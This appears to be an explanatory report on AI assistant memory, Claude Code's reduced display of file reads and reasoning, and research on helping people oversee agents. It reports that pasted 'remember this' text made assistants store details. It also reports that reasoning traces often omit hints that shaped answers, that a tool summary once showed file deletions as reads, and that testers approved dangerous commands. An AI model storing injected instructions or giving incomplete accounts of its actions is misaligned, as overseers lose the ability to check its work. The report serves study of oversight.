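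Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the memories. It labelled 7% as containing health information or other especially sensitive data, although OpenAI's policy was not to save such details unless the user asked. It labelled 52% as containing psychological information, such as one user's fear of failure over career decisions. This category also included ordinary preferences and goals, so most of it was less intimate than its name suggests. The figures for sensitive data are approximate, since human checkers agreed with the model only 74% of the time on personal data.

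Most of the memories were faithful to the conversations. GPT-4o classified 77% of them as direct statements, paraphrases or summaries of what users had written, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. One person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". The 65 people with any saved memories had about 32 each, so 9% would be roughly three doubtful entries per person. Some of these may have been correct, because GPT-4o had no access to files that users had uploaded.

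A memory can also be wrong about the user even if it accurately reflects the conversation. For example, a father who asks for vegan recipes may be cooking for his daughter. This study examined saved memories, so it does not show how accurate the newer summaries are.

### Whether people know, and how they react

*Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted software development, found that 15 of 20 participants knew information could carry over between ChatGPT conversations, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. Fourteen reviewed their saved memories during the study. Some participants liked ChatGPT to remember a software project but were less comfortable with it keeping personal information across unrelated chats. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study, found that some users did not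 know about the tools for managing memory, and that users wanted to see how memory influenced the answers.

The idea of showing people a chatbot's profile of them goes back to *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Its experimental system, TalkTuner, displayed the chatbot's current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the conversation, with a confidence percentage for each. A user could, for example, pin the gender to "Male", and the chatbot would rewrite its answer to match.

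TalkTuner's users could see how an assumption changed the answers. A ChatGPT user can try something similar by repeating a question in an unpersonalised temporary chat, but this is a rougher test because the two answers may differ by chance, and the comparison does not show which memory caused a difference.

Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew inferences about people from their exported ChatGPT histories, and showed 18 regular users a total of 215 inferences about themselves. The users were more curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences misrepresented them, while others were correct but the users wanted them hidden or thought the system didn't need them. Some users wanted errors corrected or removed. Others accepted an accurate inference but wanted to limit who could use it.

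These reactions may be milder than average, because people who agree to upload their chat histories for research are probably less worried about privacy than those who refuse. The researchers' tool also generated the inferences, so participants were reacting to what a model could infer about them, which may differ from what ChatGPT had stored.

Dash and colleagues tried to prevent sensitive inferences with a system that rewords a request so that it no longer describes the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94% of the reworded requests prevented the sensitive information from being tied to the user. The researchers judged whether a request kept its purpose by how similar the two versions were in meaning, but that doesn't establish that the answer would be as useful. Someone who really needs to quit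 may want advice that takes that need into account.

### Gemini, Claude and Copilot

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) compared assistants by having two invented people, with 83 kinds of personal detail, chat with each product in June and July 2026. The researchers then checked any list of memories the product displayed and asked it about the details. In the table, the first two columns count details out of 83. The last two show how often an assistant revealed the right detail when asked directly, first with only its persistent memory switched on and then after the researchers had deleted everything.

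| Assistant | Details found by any method | Details on a list the user could read | Revealed before deletion | Revealed after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 33 | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 33 | 0 | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Google Gemini | 28 | 0 | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 26 | 21 | 10.1% | 0.6% |

Claude displayed most of what it had stored. Willison had also praised Claude's design because people can see in the conversation when it uses tools to search past chats. Gemini displayed nothing. After deletion, direct questions to Gemini revealed nothing, but indirect ones still drew out details 2.9% of the time. A product can therefore be poor at showing people what it remembers and still be fairly good at forgetting it.

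ChatGPT's result after deletion is the most worrying because ChatGPT mentioned ulcerative colitis and the approval of a work visa, which are much harder to guess than whether someone drinks alcohol. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time, so the result might improve with a longer wait. Two invented people are also too few for precise rates.

The researchers also had the invented users paste in text containing phrases such as "remember this", as a forwarded e-mail might. The number of stored details rose from 33 to 54 for Copilot and from 26 to 39 for Claude. Someone who only wanted a summary of such an e-mail could end up with its contents in their profile.

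Stored details can reach other people too. In a proof-of-concept test, Gemini included 59 of the 83 details at least once in the e-mails it sent, even though the conversations had not supplied them. The researchers designed the test to draw these details out, so ordinary e-mails would probably reveal fewer.

### Advertising and signs of frustration

OpenAI uses memory to choose ads as well as to personalise answers. It began testing ads in the United States in February 2026 and shows them only on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that if a user has personalised ads and memory turned on, ChatGPT may use memories and recent chats to select an ad. Users can switch this off separately, although the current chat still influences which ads they see. Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

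OpenAI says advertisers cannot see chats or memories, and receive only aggregate figures such as views and clicks. It also says that ads do not affect ChatGPT's answers and do not appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics. Monteiro and colleagues found that participants were much less comfortable with advertisers using inferences than with the assistant's company doing so, and these limits address part of that concern. But a parent who once asked how to get a baby to sleep could still see an ad for a pushchair while asking about something else.

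Companies can also record things about users that don't appear in any memory list. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of code. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that developers found Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, appeared to scan prompts for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", then log that the user had expressed negativity. It matched patterns of text, without using AI.

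Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the code, told the magazine that the signal did not change Claude's responses. He described it as a way to see whether users were getting more frustrated from one release to the next. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was more concerned that a company could later use such a signal for another purpose. ChatGPT's model could read the ratings of "interaction quality" in Willison's summary, so they were closer to affecting answers than Claude's signal was.

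### Fewer repeated instructions, and answers that are hard to contest

OpenAI makes a good case for memory with the example of an underwater photographer who asks what to buy so that a camera can control its flashes automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the photographer to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it recommends a trigger for the photographer's camera and housing, and warns that probably no single trigger will work fully with both flashes. The photographer could have listed their equipment each time, but a beginner might not know which details matter.

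Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own test results. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and success at keeping memories current from 52.2% to 75.1%. ChatGPT's memory is still not reliable enough for facts such as a nut allergy. Willison's complaint about the sign was that ChatGPT used a memory unrelated to his request, and none of the three measures directly tests for that.

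A mistaken memory can be hard to contest when the answer looks reasonable. Suppose a man asks several times for vegetarian restaurants because a friend is visiting, and ChatGPT concludes that the man is vegetarian. Months later he asks for a good restaurant near the station. ChatGPT adds "vegetarian" to its search and returns five well-reviewed restaurants, leaving out the grill he would have liked best. If Sources lists the old chat, he can mark it as not relevant and ask again, but otherwise he has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

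An accurate memory can be unwelcome too. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a father whose automatic Facebook "Year in Review" showed pictures of his daughter, who had recently died. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" would help in such a case, but only after the first mention.

Smashing Magazine's advice that a system should state its interpretation would help with mistakes like the restaurant search. ChatGPT already does this in OpenAI's example, where it begins its answer to the photographer by naming the camera, housing and flashes it remembers. If the restaurant answer began "Looking for vegetarian restaurants, as you've asked for before", the man could correct the mistake without opening his settings or reading his profile.

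## Claude Code and how much of its work it shows

Claude Code is an agent that reads and edits a project's files and runs commands, usually in a terminal (a text-only window). In early 2026 Anthropic changed its default behaviour. It stopped showing the names of the files Claude was reading, hid Claude's reasoning, and then reduced how much Claude reasoned. Users could reverse each change if they knew about it and found the right setting.

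### "Read 3 files"

Before version 2.1.20, which Anthropic released on 27 January, Claude Code showed the path of each file it read and the text of each search. The new version replaced these details with lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern". The release notes, in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.20*, mention these collapsed lines only to explain that "Reading" would change to "Read" when Claude finished.

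Developers wanted the file names mostly so that they could stop Claude early. In a Hacker News discussion with Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, a chief technology officer said that several unrelated parts of a company's code may contain the word "payment", and that at least once a day a hurried prompt sent Claude to the wrong one. If Claude had to fix refunds for online orders but opened four files about refunds in shops, the old display would show the wrong folder within seconds. The new display would show only "Read 4 files".

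Another developer had often used the names to interrupt Claude and give it more context. This saved thousands of tokens, the units of text that count towards a user's allowance. In the thread *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* (2026), a third developer wanted to catch Claude before it changed files nobody had asked it to touch.

Cherny replied that the display had to change because Claude now worked for much longer. When Anthropic first released Claude Code, the model could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. Opus 4.6 often ran for minutes, hours or days, and a list of everything it did would make the important actions hard to find. Terminals also have little space, and some are slow to display text, though several developers thought this was a weak excuse. Cherny described the shorter display as progressive disclosure. Anthropic's staff had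 tried it for over a month, and he said most users preferred it but gave no figures.

Claude Code already had a verbose mode, which showed file paths along with Claude's reasoning and the output of its subagents, the helper agents that take on parts of a task. After the complaints, Anthropic changed this mode to show mainly the file paths and moved the other details behind the shortcut Ctrl+O. Many developers had asked for this, but the name put them off. Some kept replying that they wanted the paths, not verbose mode, and Cherny agreed that Anthropic probably should have renamed it.

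The original verbose mode was especially bad for blind users. A screen-reader user told Cherny that sighted people could skip the extra text, but a screen reader speaks every line in order. This left blind users to choose between "no information" and "all information".

On 17 February, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026), Claude Code also began to show the current file or search under the summary line while Claude was working. This would help the technology officer, who only wanted to check the first few seconds, but not someone who came back from lunch and wanted to know what Claude had read, because the names disappeared when the line collapsed. An unofficial patch, *show file in collapsed read*, puts them back in the finished line. According to its description, Claude Code already had the names and was discarding them.

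A summary can also be wrong. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* lists a fix for commands that deleted or overwrote files but appeared in the transcript as a search or a read. A developer who saw only a search listed would have little reason to open the details and find the deletion.

### Hiding Claude's reasoning

In February Anthropic also stopped displaying Claude's reasoning by default. Cherny later explained that "most people don't look at it" and that leaving it out reduced delays. He said the change didn't affect how much Claude reasoned. Users could restore the display with the `showThinkingSummaries` setting. Anthropic's *Week 14 · March 30* (2026), a digest of new features, lists the new default under "Other wins".

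As the setting's name suggests, users had been seeing summaries of the reasoning and not the full trace.

| What the product shows | What a user can learn | What the user cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Everything the model wrote while working, including plans it abandoned | Influences that the model did not write down |
| Summary | The main plan and some of the model's assumptions | Those influences, and anything the summary leaves out or gets wrong |
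| No reasoning | Only Claude's actions and its answer | Why Claude chose them, unless it explains this in the answer |

Since generating a summary takes time, one user asked to see the full trace instead. Others replied that Anthropic would not allow this because competitors could train their own models on it. That was their inference, as Cherny gave only delays and lack of use as reasons.

Even a full trace can leave out what produced an answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by giving models hints, checking that the models had used them, and counting how often the reasoning mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. A reply to Cherny quotes these results.

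If traces mention 25% of the influences on Claude's answers, finding no mention of one is only slightly reassuring. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a misleading comment in the code affected Claude's answer, then reads the whole trace and finds nothing about the comment. There was a 75% chance of this if the comment did affect the answer, and we can assume it was certain if the comment did not. The probability that the comment affected the answer is then 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.5), or about 43%, only seven percentage points lower than her initial estimate.

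Those models are much older than Opus 4.6, so its rate may be different. The test also measured what traces leave out, but developers often read them for what they contain. One user, reading Claude's reasoning, regularly noticed that he had forgotten an instruction. Another often saw Claude decide that it needed to look for several things and then not do so, so he could step in. A trace can help in both cases even if it doesn't fully explain why Claude acted. But a third user had often seen Claude write confused reasoning and then do the right thing, so interrupting whenever the reasoning looks wrong would sometimes waste good work.

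A fault in March 2026 provided some evidence that Claude's reasoning affects what it does. Claude Code kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from the conversation, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says this made Claude forgetful, repetitive and prone to odd tool choices. If the reasoning were only a justification written after the fact, deleting it should have mattered much less. However, this was not a controlled experiment, and it does not show that the reasoning includes everything that influenced Claude.

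Developers lost more reliable information when Anthropic removed the file names than when it hid the reasoning. A file path records what Claude opened, while the reasoning is text the model generated, and users saw only a summary of it. Without the reasoning, they could still judge the finished code, but seeing it had sometimes let them spot a misunderstanding before Claude wrote any code.

### Lowering the default effort

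Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much the model thinks. More thinking generally improves the result, but it takes longer and uses more of the user's allowance. In February Anthropic set the default to high for Opus 4.6. For some users, Claude then thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was slightly less intelligent but much faster at medium effort on most tasks, so Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March.

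Claude Code announced the change in a dialog that explained why and let people opt out. Users soon complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup, an effort control, and the keyword "ultrathink", which requests high effort for one message. According to Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, most users still kept medium effort. One user told Cherny that he had not known about the new default until the quality "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day of work as a result.

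On 5 March Anthropic added the effort level to the logo and the progress indicator, but on 10 March it replaced a persistent icon showing the level with a brief notification.

According to the postmortem, Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. Anthropic's release notes for that day list the change only for Team and Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through an API key or another cloud provider. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) lists it for Pro and Max users, so they may have stayed on medium for about two weeks longer.

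### Telling a setting from a fault

Two other problems made the effect of the new default harder to recognise. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour away. Claude Code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, when the user returned, but because of the bug described above, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. This also used up users' allowances faster, because Claude Code could no longer reuse text it had already processed. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

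On 16 April, Anthropic instructed Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and to keep most final answers under 100 words. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. By the postmortem's dates, only the bug overlapped with the lower default, for nearly two weeks. If Pro and Max subscribers stayed on medium until the week of 20 April, they experienced both the bug and the word limits while on that setting.

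A user could have fixed the first problem by raising the effort and the second by starting a new session, but would have needed to know which to try. Claude's work also varies from task to task. Suppose a fault reduces the share of tasks it completes from 80% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need to try about 2,900 tasks with the fault and 2,900 without it. Severe forgetfulness would be much easier to notice, though its cause might still be hard to identify.

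Anthropic had far more data, but it also struggled when it began investigating complaints in early March, because they were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The deletion bug passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated internal experiment made it harder to reproduce, and a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most terminal sessions. After the investigation, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version.

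The hidden reasoning also complicated users' investigations. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 session files containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that she concluded Claude had started editing code before reading enough of it. Cherny replied to one detailed analysis that when Claude Code hid the reasoning, session files did not store it. Someone searching those files could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had stopped thinking.

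He agreed that other changes could have reduced the amount of thinking. Since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had adjusted its own thinking time. He also pointed to the medium default, but that came too late to explain the part of the decline that the analysis dated to before the end of February.

LeadDev blames Anthropic's silence for users' loss of trust. This is only partly fair, since the program displayed a notice about the lower effort, and Cherny discussed it publicly before the postmortem. But Anthropic introduced the word limit without telling users. Kris Kang of the software company JetBrains told LeadDev that after an unannounced change, developers have to guess whether the problem is their code, their prompt, the model or the tools. Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre wanted companies to tell users about a problem as soon as they start investigating it. Anthropic could have done this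 in March, before it knew the cause.

Willison (2026) observed that the complaints were justified, but that all three problems came from the software around the models, not the models themselves. In its postmortem, Anthropic also claimed that it never intentionally degraded its models. Less than seven weeks later, it announced the invisible limit on Fable 5.

### Why people keep the default

People who keep a default may prefer it, have no strong opinion, or not know that they can change it. Most users kept the default of medium effort, but Anthropic changed the default back to high because users said they would rather start there and choose less effort for simple tasks.

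Anthropic could find out how much the default itself matters by randomly assigning new users medium or high effort. Suppose 85% of each group keeps the setting it started with. Since only 15% of people would switch away from medium and 15% from high, at least 70% would keep whichever setting they were given. The 85% in each group would then not be good evidence that most people preferred that setting.

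Cherny's point that most people do not look at Claude's reasoning has the same problem. The reasoning and the file names are easy to reach, but, as with Office 2000's short menus, people have to suspect that something useful is missing before they look for it.

Cherny could still be right about most users. Someone who runs several agents at once cannot follow every file the agents open, and could miss the one line that matters in a long list. These users may do better by checking the finished work. But an expert who knows the code well can use the same list to catch a mistake that would take much longer to find afterwards.

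A detail can be valuable even if it rarely matters, so a low rate of use doesn't settle which group should determine the default. Suppose an expert spends two seconds checking the file names in each of 100 tasks. In two of them she finds Claude in the wrong folder, and stopping it saves ten minutes each time. She spends just over three minutes checking and saves twenty. A colleague who leaves Claude running overnight would save nothing, because he would see the names too late to interrupt.

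Anthropic could compare the two readings by showing file names to a random half of the users who had not chosen a setting. It could measure how much work Claude did in the wrong place before users stopped it, how often they undid its edits, and how long each task took. Counting interruptions alone would be misleading, since people may also stop Claude when it is on the right track. If both groups did equally well, the names were mostly unnecessary. If people with the names caught mistakes sooner and undid fewer edits, hiding them did harm. Anthropic would also need to compare results for experts on large projects separately, because a large benefit to a few people might not show up in the average.

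A second experiment could test whether people knew they could view the file names. One developer suggested that Claude Code should explain how to do so for a few days after the change. If Anthropic showed that message to some users and many of them turned the names on and kept them on, the earlier lack of use would be partly due to people not knowing about the option.

The company also collects less direct evidence. In March it added a survey about session quality, and the code that Scientific American described appeared to log signs of frustration. Both could show that users had become less happy after a release, but neither would detect a case where Claude read the wrong file and the developer was satisfied because she never noticed.

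In February Cherny thought it was too early to hide more, but that Anthropic might be able to as models improved. In April Anthropic added an optional focus view, which shows the user's prompt, a one-line summary of Claude's actions with the size of its edits, and the final response. In August, according to a feature digest from Anthropic (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, many of Claude's actions go through an automatic check, which decides whether Claude can proceed without asking the user.

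## Experiments on showing users the choices an agent made for them

A teacher asks an AI agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults. She mentions the ages because she expects young children to pay less. She reviews the agent's steps, checks that its price matches the one on the aquarium's website, and tells it to buy the tickets. When she arrives with the class, she owes a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state.

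*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) uses this invented case to distinguish a task-valid result, which satisfies the request as written, from a user-valid one, which also suits the person who made it. The price was task-valid because the teacher hadn't said where the children lived. A more capable agent could read the website perfectly and still make this mistake, because it couldn't see the children's addresses and the teacher, who knew where they lived, didn't know that it affected the price.

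She did check the agent's work, so a more detailed record might not have helped her. A log entry for a "resident ticket" would help only if she noticed it and realised there was another price, and adding more entries would make it harder to find. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty of giving people enough detail without overwhelming them.

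In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work could contain defects that caused no visible failure. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but not in ways that would have exposed such a defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some tasks than on others.

### Showing alternatives after the agent finishes

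Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues propose an agentic path map, which shows other choices the agent could have made and where each would have led. The agent works without interruption, and the user reviews the alternatives at the end.

Suppose the aquarium charges $20 for a child who lives in the state, $28 for one who doesn't, and $30 for any adult. The agent's price of $1,180 assumes that all the children live in the state. A path map could also show that the group would pay $1,580 if none of them did. If the teacher knows that eight of them live across the border, she can work out the correct price of $1,244 before she buys anything.

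A complete map would soon become unreadable, since ten yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 combinations. The researchers reviewed 56 papers about systems that display alternatives and listed the decisions a designer must make, such as how many alternatives to show and whether to mark a preferred one. They then ran an experiment on the number of alternatives.

The experiment used data analysis, where competent analysts can reach different answers from the same data. The two questions were whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether size affects who wins fights between capuchin monkeys. For each question, the researchers used nine analyses that experts had designed and an AI agent had carried out. The analyses differed in, for example, the statistical model and the other factors they included, and their results ranged from positive to negative.

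The researchers recruited 48 participants, mostly through their university, who knew some statistics but were not experts. Each participant saw a single analysis for one question and several for the other. The single analysis always had either the lowest or the highest result. For the question with several analyses, half the participants saw those with the lowest, middle and highest results, and the other half saw all nine. Participants gave their best estimate and a range of plausible answers before and after seeing the analyses.

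### How far people followed an extreme result

The researchers measured overreliance by the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the result they see:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 10, sees advice of 30 and changes their estimate to 26, the weight is (26 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.8. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

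When people saw several analyses, they gave an extreme result 0.28 less weight on average. For the person in the example, a drop from 0.8 to 0.52 would lower the final estimate from 26 to 20.4.

The table shows all seven predictions the researchers registered in advance. The last three concern cognitive load, which participants rated on a scale from 1 to 9. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, extraneous load comes from how it is presented, and germane load is the effort that helps people learn.

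| Measure | Change when people saw several analyses | Probability that the prediction was right |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | 0.28 lower | 99.9% |
| Distance between the final estimate and the middle result | 0.95 standardised units smaller | 96% |
| Range of plausible answers | Wider by 2% of the slider's length | 74% |
| Time spent reviewing | 138 seconds longer | Over 99.9% |
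| Intrinsic load | 0.67 points higher | 99% |
| Extraneous load | 0.41 points higher | 95% |
| Germane load | 0.18 points higher | 82% |

The experiment is good evidence that people who see one result tend to follow it, even when other reasonable analyses disagree. It is much weaker evidence that seeing the disagreement made them less certain, because their ranges barely widened. The single result was always extreme, so the experiment tested something close to the worst case. The researchers also departed from their registered plan by excluding weights below −0.5 or above 1.5 after finding large outliers, and some participants found the questions about their beliefs confusing.

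People who gave less weight to an extreme result didn't necessarily rely less on the AI. Five participants described settling on the middle analysis, which the AI also produced. In the aquarium example, settling on the midpoint between the two prices would give the teacher $1,380, which is $136 too much. She needs to combine the alternatives with something she knows about the children. Participants had no such private knowledge about the affairs or the monkeys, so the experiment did not test whether a path map helps people find the result that is right for them.

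It did test whether participants would think of alternatives unprompted. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different model or factor. Ten more said in general terms that they would change the model or a factor. One of them wanted to try other approaches but was too out of practice to think of any. Experts might have named more alternatives, but most people who use an agent are not experts in every task they give it.

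Two-thirds of the participants preferred the display with several analyses. Some felt it gave them more of a role. Two worried it would encourage people to pick whichever analysis gave the answer they wanted, and one participant did choose the analysis closest to their existing belief.

Showing nine analyses instead of three seemed to lower the weight on extreme results by a further 0.08, add 26 seconds of reviewing and slightly reduce germane load. The uncertainty around each difference included zero, so nine could have been better or worse than three. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues suggest showing a small sample as a promising compromise. That would spare users some reading but might not save any computing, because the researchers needed all nine results to pick the lowest, middle and highest.

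### Showing choices while the agent works

A path map appears after the agent has finished, when the user may have waited several minutes for a result based on a wrong assumption. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) from the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind looked for a way to reveal such assumptions earlier. They began by interviewing 12 regular users of agents at a large technology company.

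Ten of the 12 participants often watched an agent to catch its mistakes, but watching tended to feel like wasted time. One had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. Claude Code's users wanted to see file names so that they could catch this kind of mistake. Most participants found the agents' reasoning hard to follow, and one without a technical background had given up evaluating it and said, "I basically trust it." The participants wanted help that they could easily ignore. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven mentioned their phones or social media.

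Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a browser extension that adds a second chat beside the agent's own. When the user sends a request, Sidecar starts collecting the conversation, the agent's visible reasoning, and any code or images the agent produces. A separate language model compares this material with the request and looks for choices the user did not specify. Once it has enough evidence, Sidecar lists these choices under "Decisions worth reviewing".

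In the researchers' example, a product manager asks for a web tool to organise a shared meal. A decision card shows her that the agent has chosen a formula that calculates the number of dishes from the number of guests. She can click on the card to see the relevant code, ask questions about it and draft a correction. Sidecar cannot change the agent's work, so the correction has no effect until she sends it herself. Sidecar also offers "explore" cards with ideas the agent has not acted on, such as tracking guests' allergies.

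Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried Sidecar. Half made short promotional videos and half built simple web tools, each spending about 15 minutes on one task with Sidecar and 15 minutes on another without it. Median waits were similar, at 72 and 76 seconds. Participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs when they had Sidecar and 35% when they didn't. They opened 45 of the 112 suggestions it showed (40%), close to the 42% of marks that people acted on in the study of Ditto.

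Afterwards they rated each experience from 1 to 7. The table gives the median ratings.

| Statement or measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | Clear difference after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5 | Yes |
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2 | 5 | Yes |
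| Attention drifted from the task | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 | Yes |
| Noticed choices they had not asked for | 5 | 6 | No |
| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5 | No |

The ratings in the last two rows are the most relevant to hidden choices, and neither clearly improved. Participants were more positive in interviews. Six said that Sidecar helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what sort of game the agent was building in time to intervene, but without Sidecar had understood this only after seeing the finished screen. Sixteen people may be too few to detect a modest improvement in the ratings. Participants may also have noticed more because they were paying attention to the task, or they may have enjoyed having something to do. Five mentioned the tool's novelty.

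The researchers also tested Sidecar as a whole, so it is impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from the decision cards rather than the chat or the explore cards. They did not plant an unwanted choice in the agent's work and count how many people found it.

Some of the extra mental demand came from thinking about the problem, which participants welcomed, but some came from working out what the suggestions meant and how they related to the agent's progress. One person felt caught in a loop of thinking ahead when they followed up one idea and Sidecar offered another. A card about an unstated choice is useful only if the user wants to make that choice. A designer who wanted a sign-up list, for example, received cards about algorithms that she had been happy to leave to the agent, when she would rather have known where it got the spacing and font.

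### Asking before acting

The agent could have spared the teacher the surcharge by asking, "Do all the children live in the state?" In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested whether coding agents do better when they can ask for missing information. They used a version of SWE-bench Verified (a set of 500 real software problems) whose instructions lacked important details. Their system separates detecting missing information from writing the code.

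This system solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. If the test used all 500 problems, the system solved 41 more. It asked fewer questions on simple tasks and did about as well as agents that had complete instructions.

Researchers usually create these vague requests by removing details from complete ones. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) explains that naturally vague requests have no complete version to compare against, so researchers can't measure how much the missing details mattered. Removing details from a complete request means that every gap in the test has a correct answer, but real users may not have decided what they want, like the traveller who was unsure about a 6 am flight. Seeing alternatives may help such a person more than a question would.

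An agent also has to find the right question. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a user asked for code to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked two less useful questions before asking about the order. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and sorted the items by ID, from lowest to highest. These models are old now, but a user of any model might see only a sorted list and not know that the model had chosen how to organize it.

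*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) decides when an agent should ask the user with a rule that resembles Horvitz's threshold rule. It instructs the agent to rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the request leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask. This works only if the agent recognises that the request leaves a choice open. An agent that treats resident tickets as the obvious choice would rate its uncertainty near zero and buy them without asking.

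*CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents which decide when to ask, including Edwards and Schuster's system, often fail to ask necessary questions. Its proposed method generates a broad set of possible questions, then discards the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions per task, it struck the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones for all four models tested. It also did better than Claude Code. The comparison comes from the method's own developers, but the approach suits the aquarium case well, since the price could depend on where the children live but not on their names.

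### How often people approve an agent's requests

Many agents already ask for permission. Claude Code, for example, traditionally asked before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless, so that figure alone does not show that users are careless. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which is a better sign that people dislike them.

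Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a permission prompt showed testers a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also benefits if customers let Claude work for longer without stopping. But the sample is large, and real users could catch several times as many dangerous commands as the testers did and still approve about half of them.

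A classifier that catches dangerous commands would not necessarily have helped the teacher, because buying aquarium tickets is harmless and she had asked for them. A permission prompt might not have helped either. She would have said yes to "Buy 56 tickets for $1,180?", which describes the action but not the assumption behind it. "Buy 50 resident child tickets and 6 adult tickets?" would have given her a chance to notice that assumption.

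Users approve plans less readily, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents. A plan covers many choices, so it contains more to disagree with than a single command, and rejecting it may be how people ask for a change. It also describes the work at a level that users can judge. They see it once, before the agent has done anything, and have not already approved 50 others.

### Comparing the remedies

In the teacher's case, a question would help if the agent recognised that residency mattered. A decision card would help if she looked at it before paying, and a path map would help if it appeared before the purchase and included residency among the alternatives.

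| Remedy | What the user has to do | Measured benefit | Measured cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | Answer before the agent continues | 69.4% of coding tasks solved, up from 61.2% | Not reported in time or effort |
| Show choices during the work | Look at the cards while waiting | Rating for considering new alternatives rose from 4 to 6 | Rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 |
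| Show alternatives afterwards | Compare the results at the end | Weight on an extreme result fell by 0.28 | 138 more seconds of reviewing |

No study has compared the three approaches directly, and the existing results cannot show which is best because each study measured something different. Edwards and Schuster measured whether the code worked, Pu and colleagues asked people about their experience, and Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues measured changes in belief. Participants in the last two studies had nothing to lose from a bad result.

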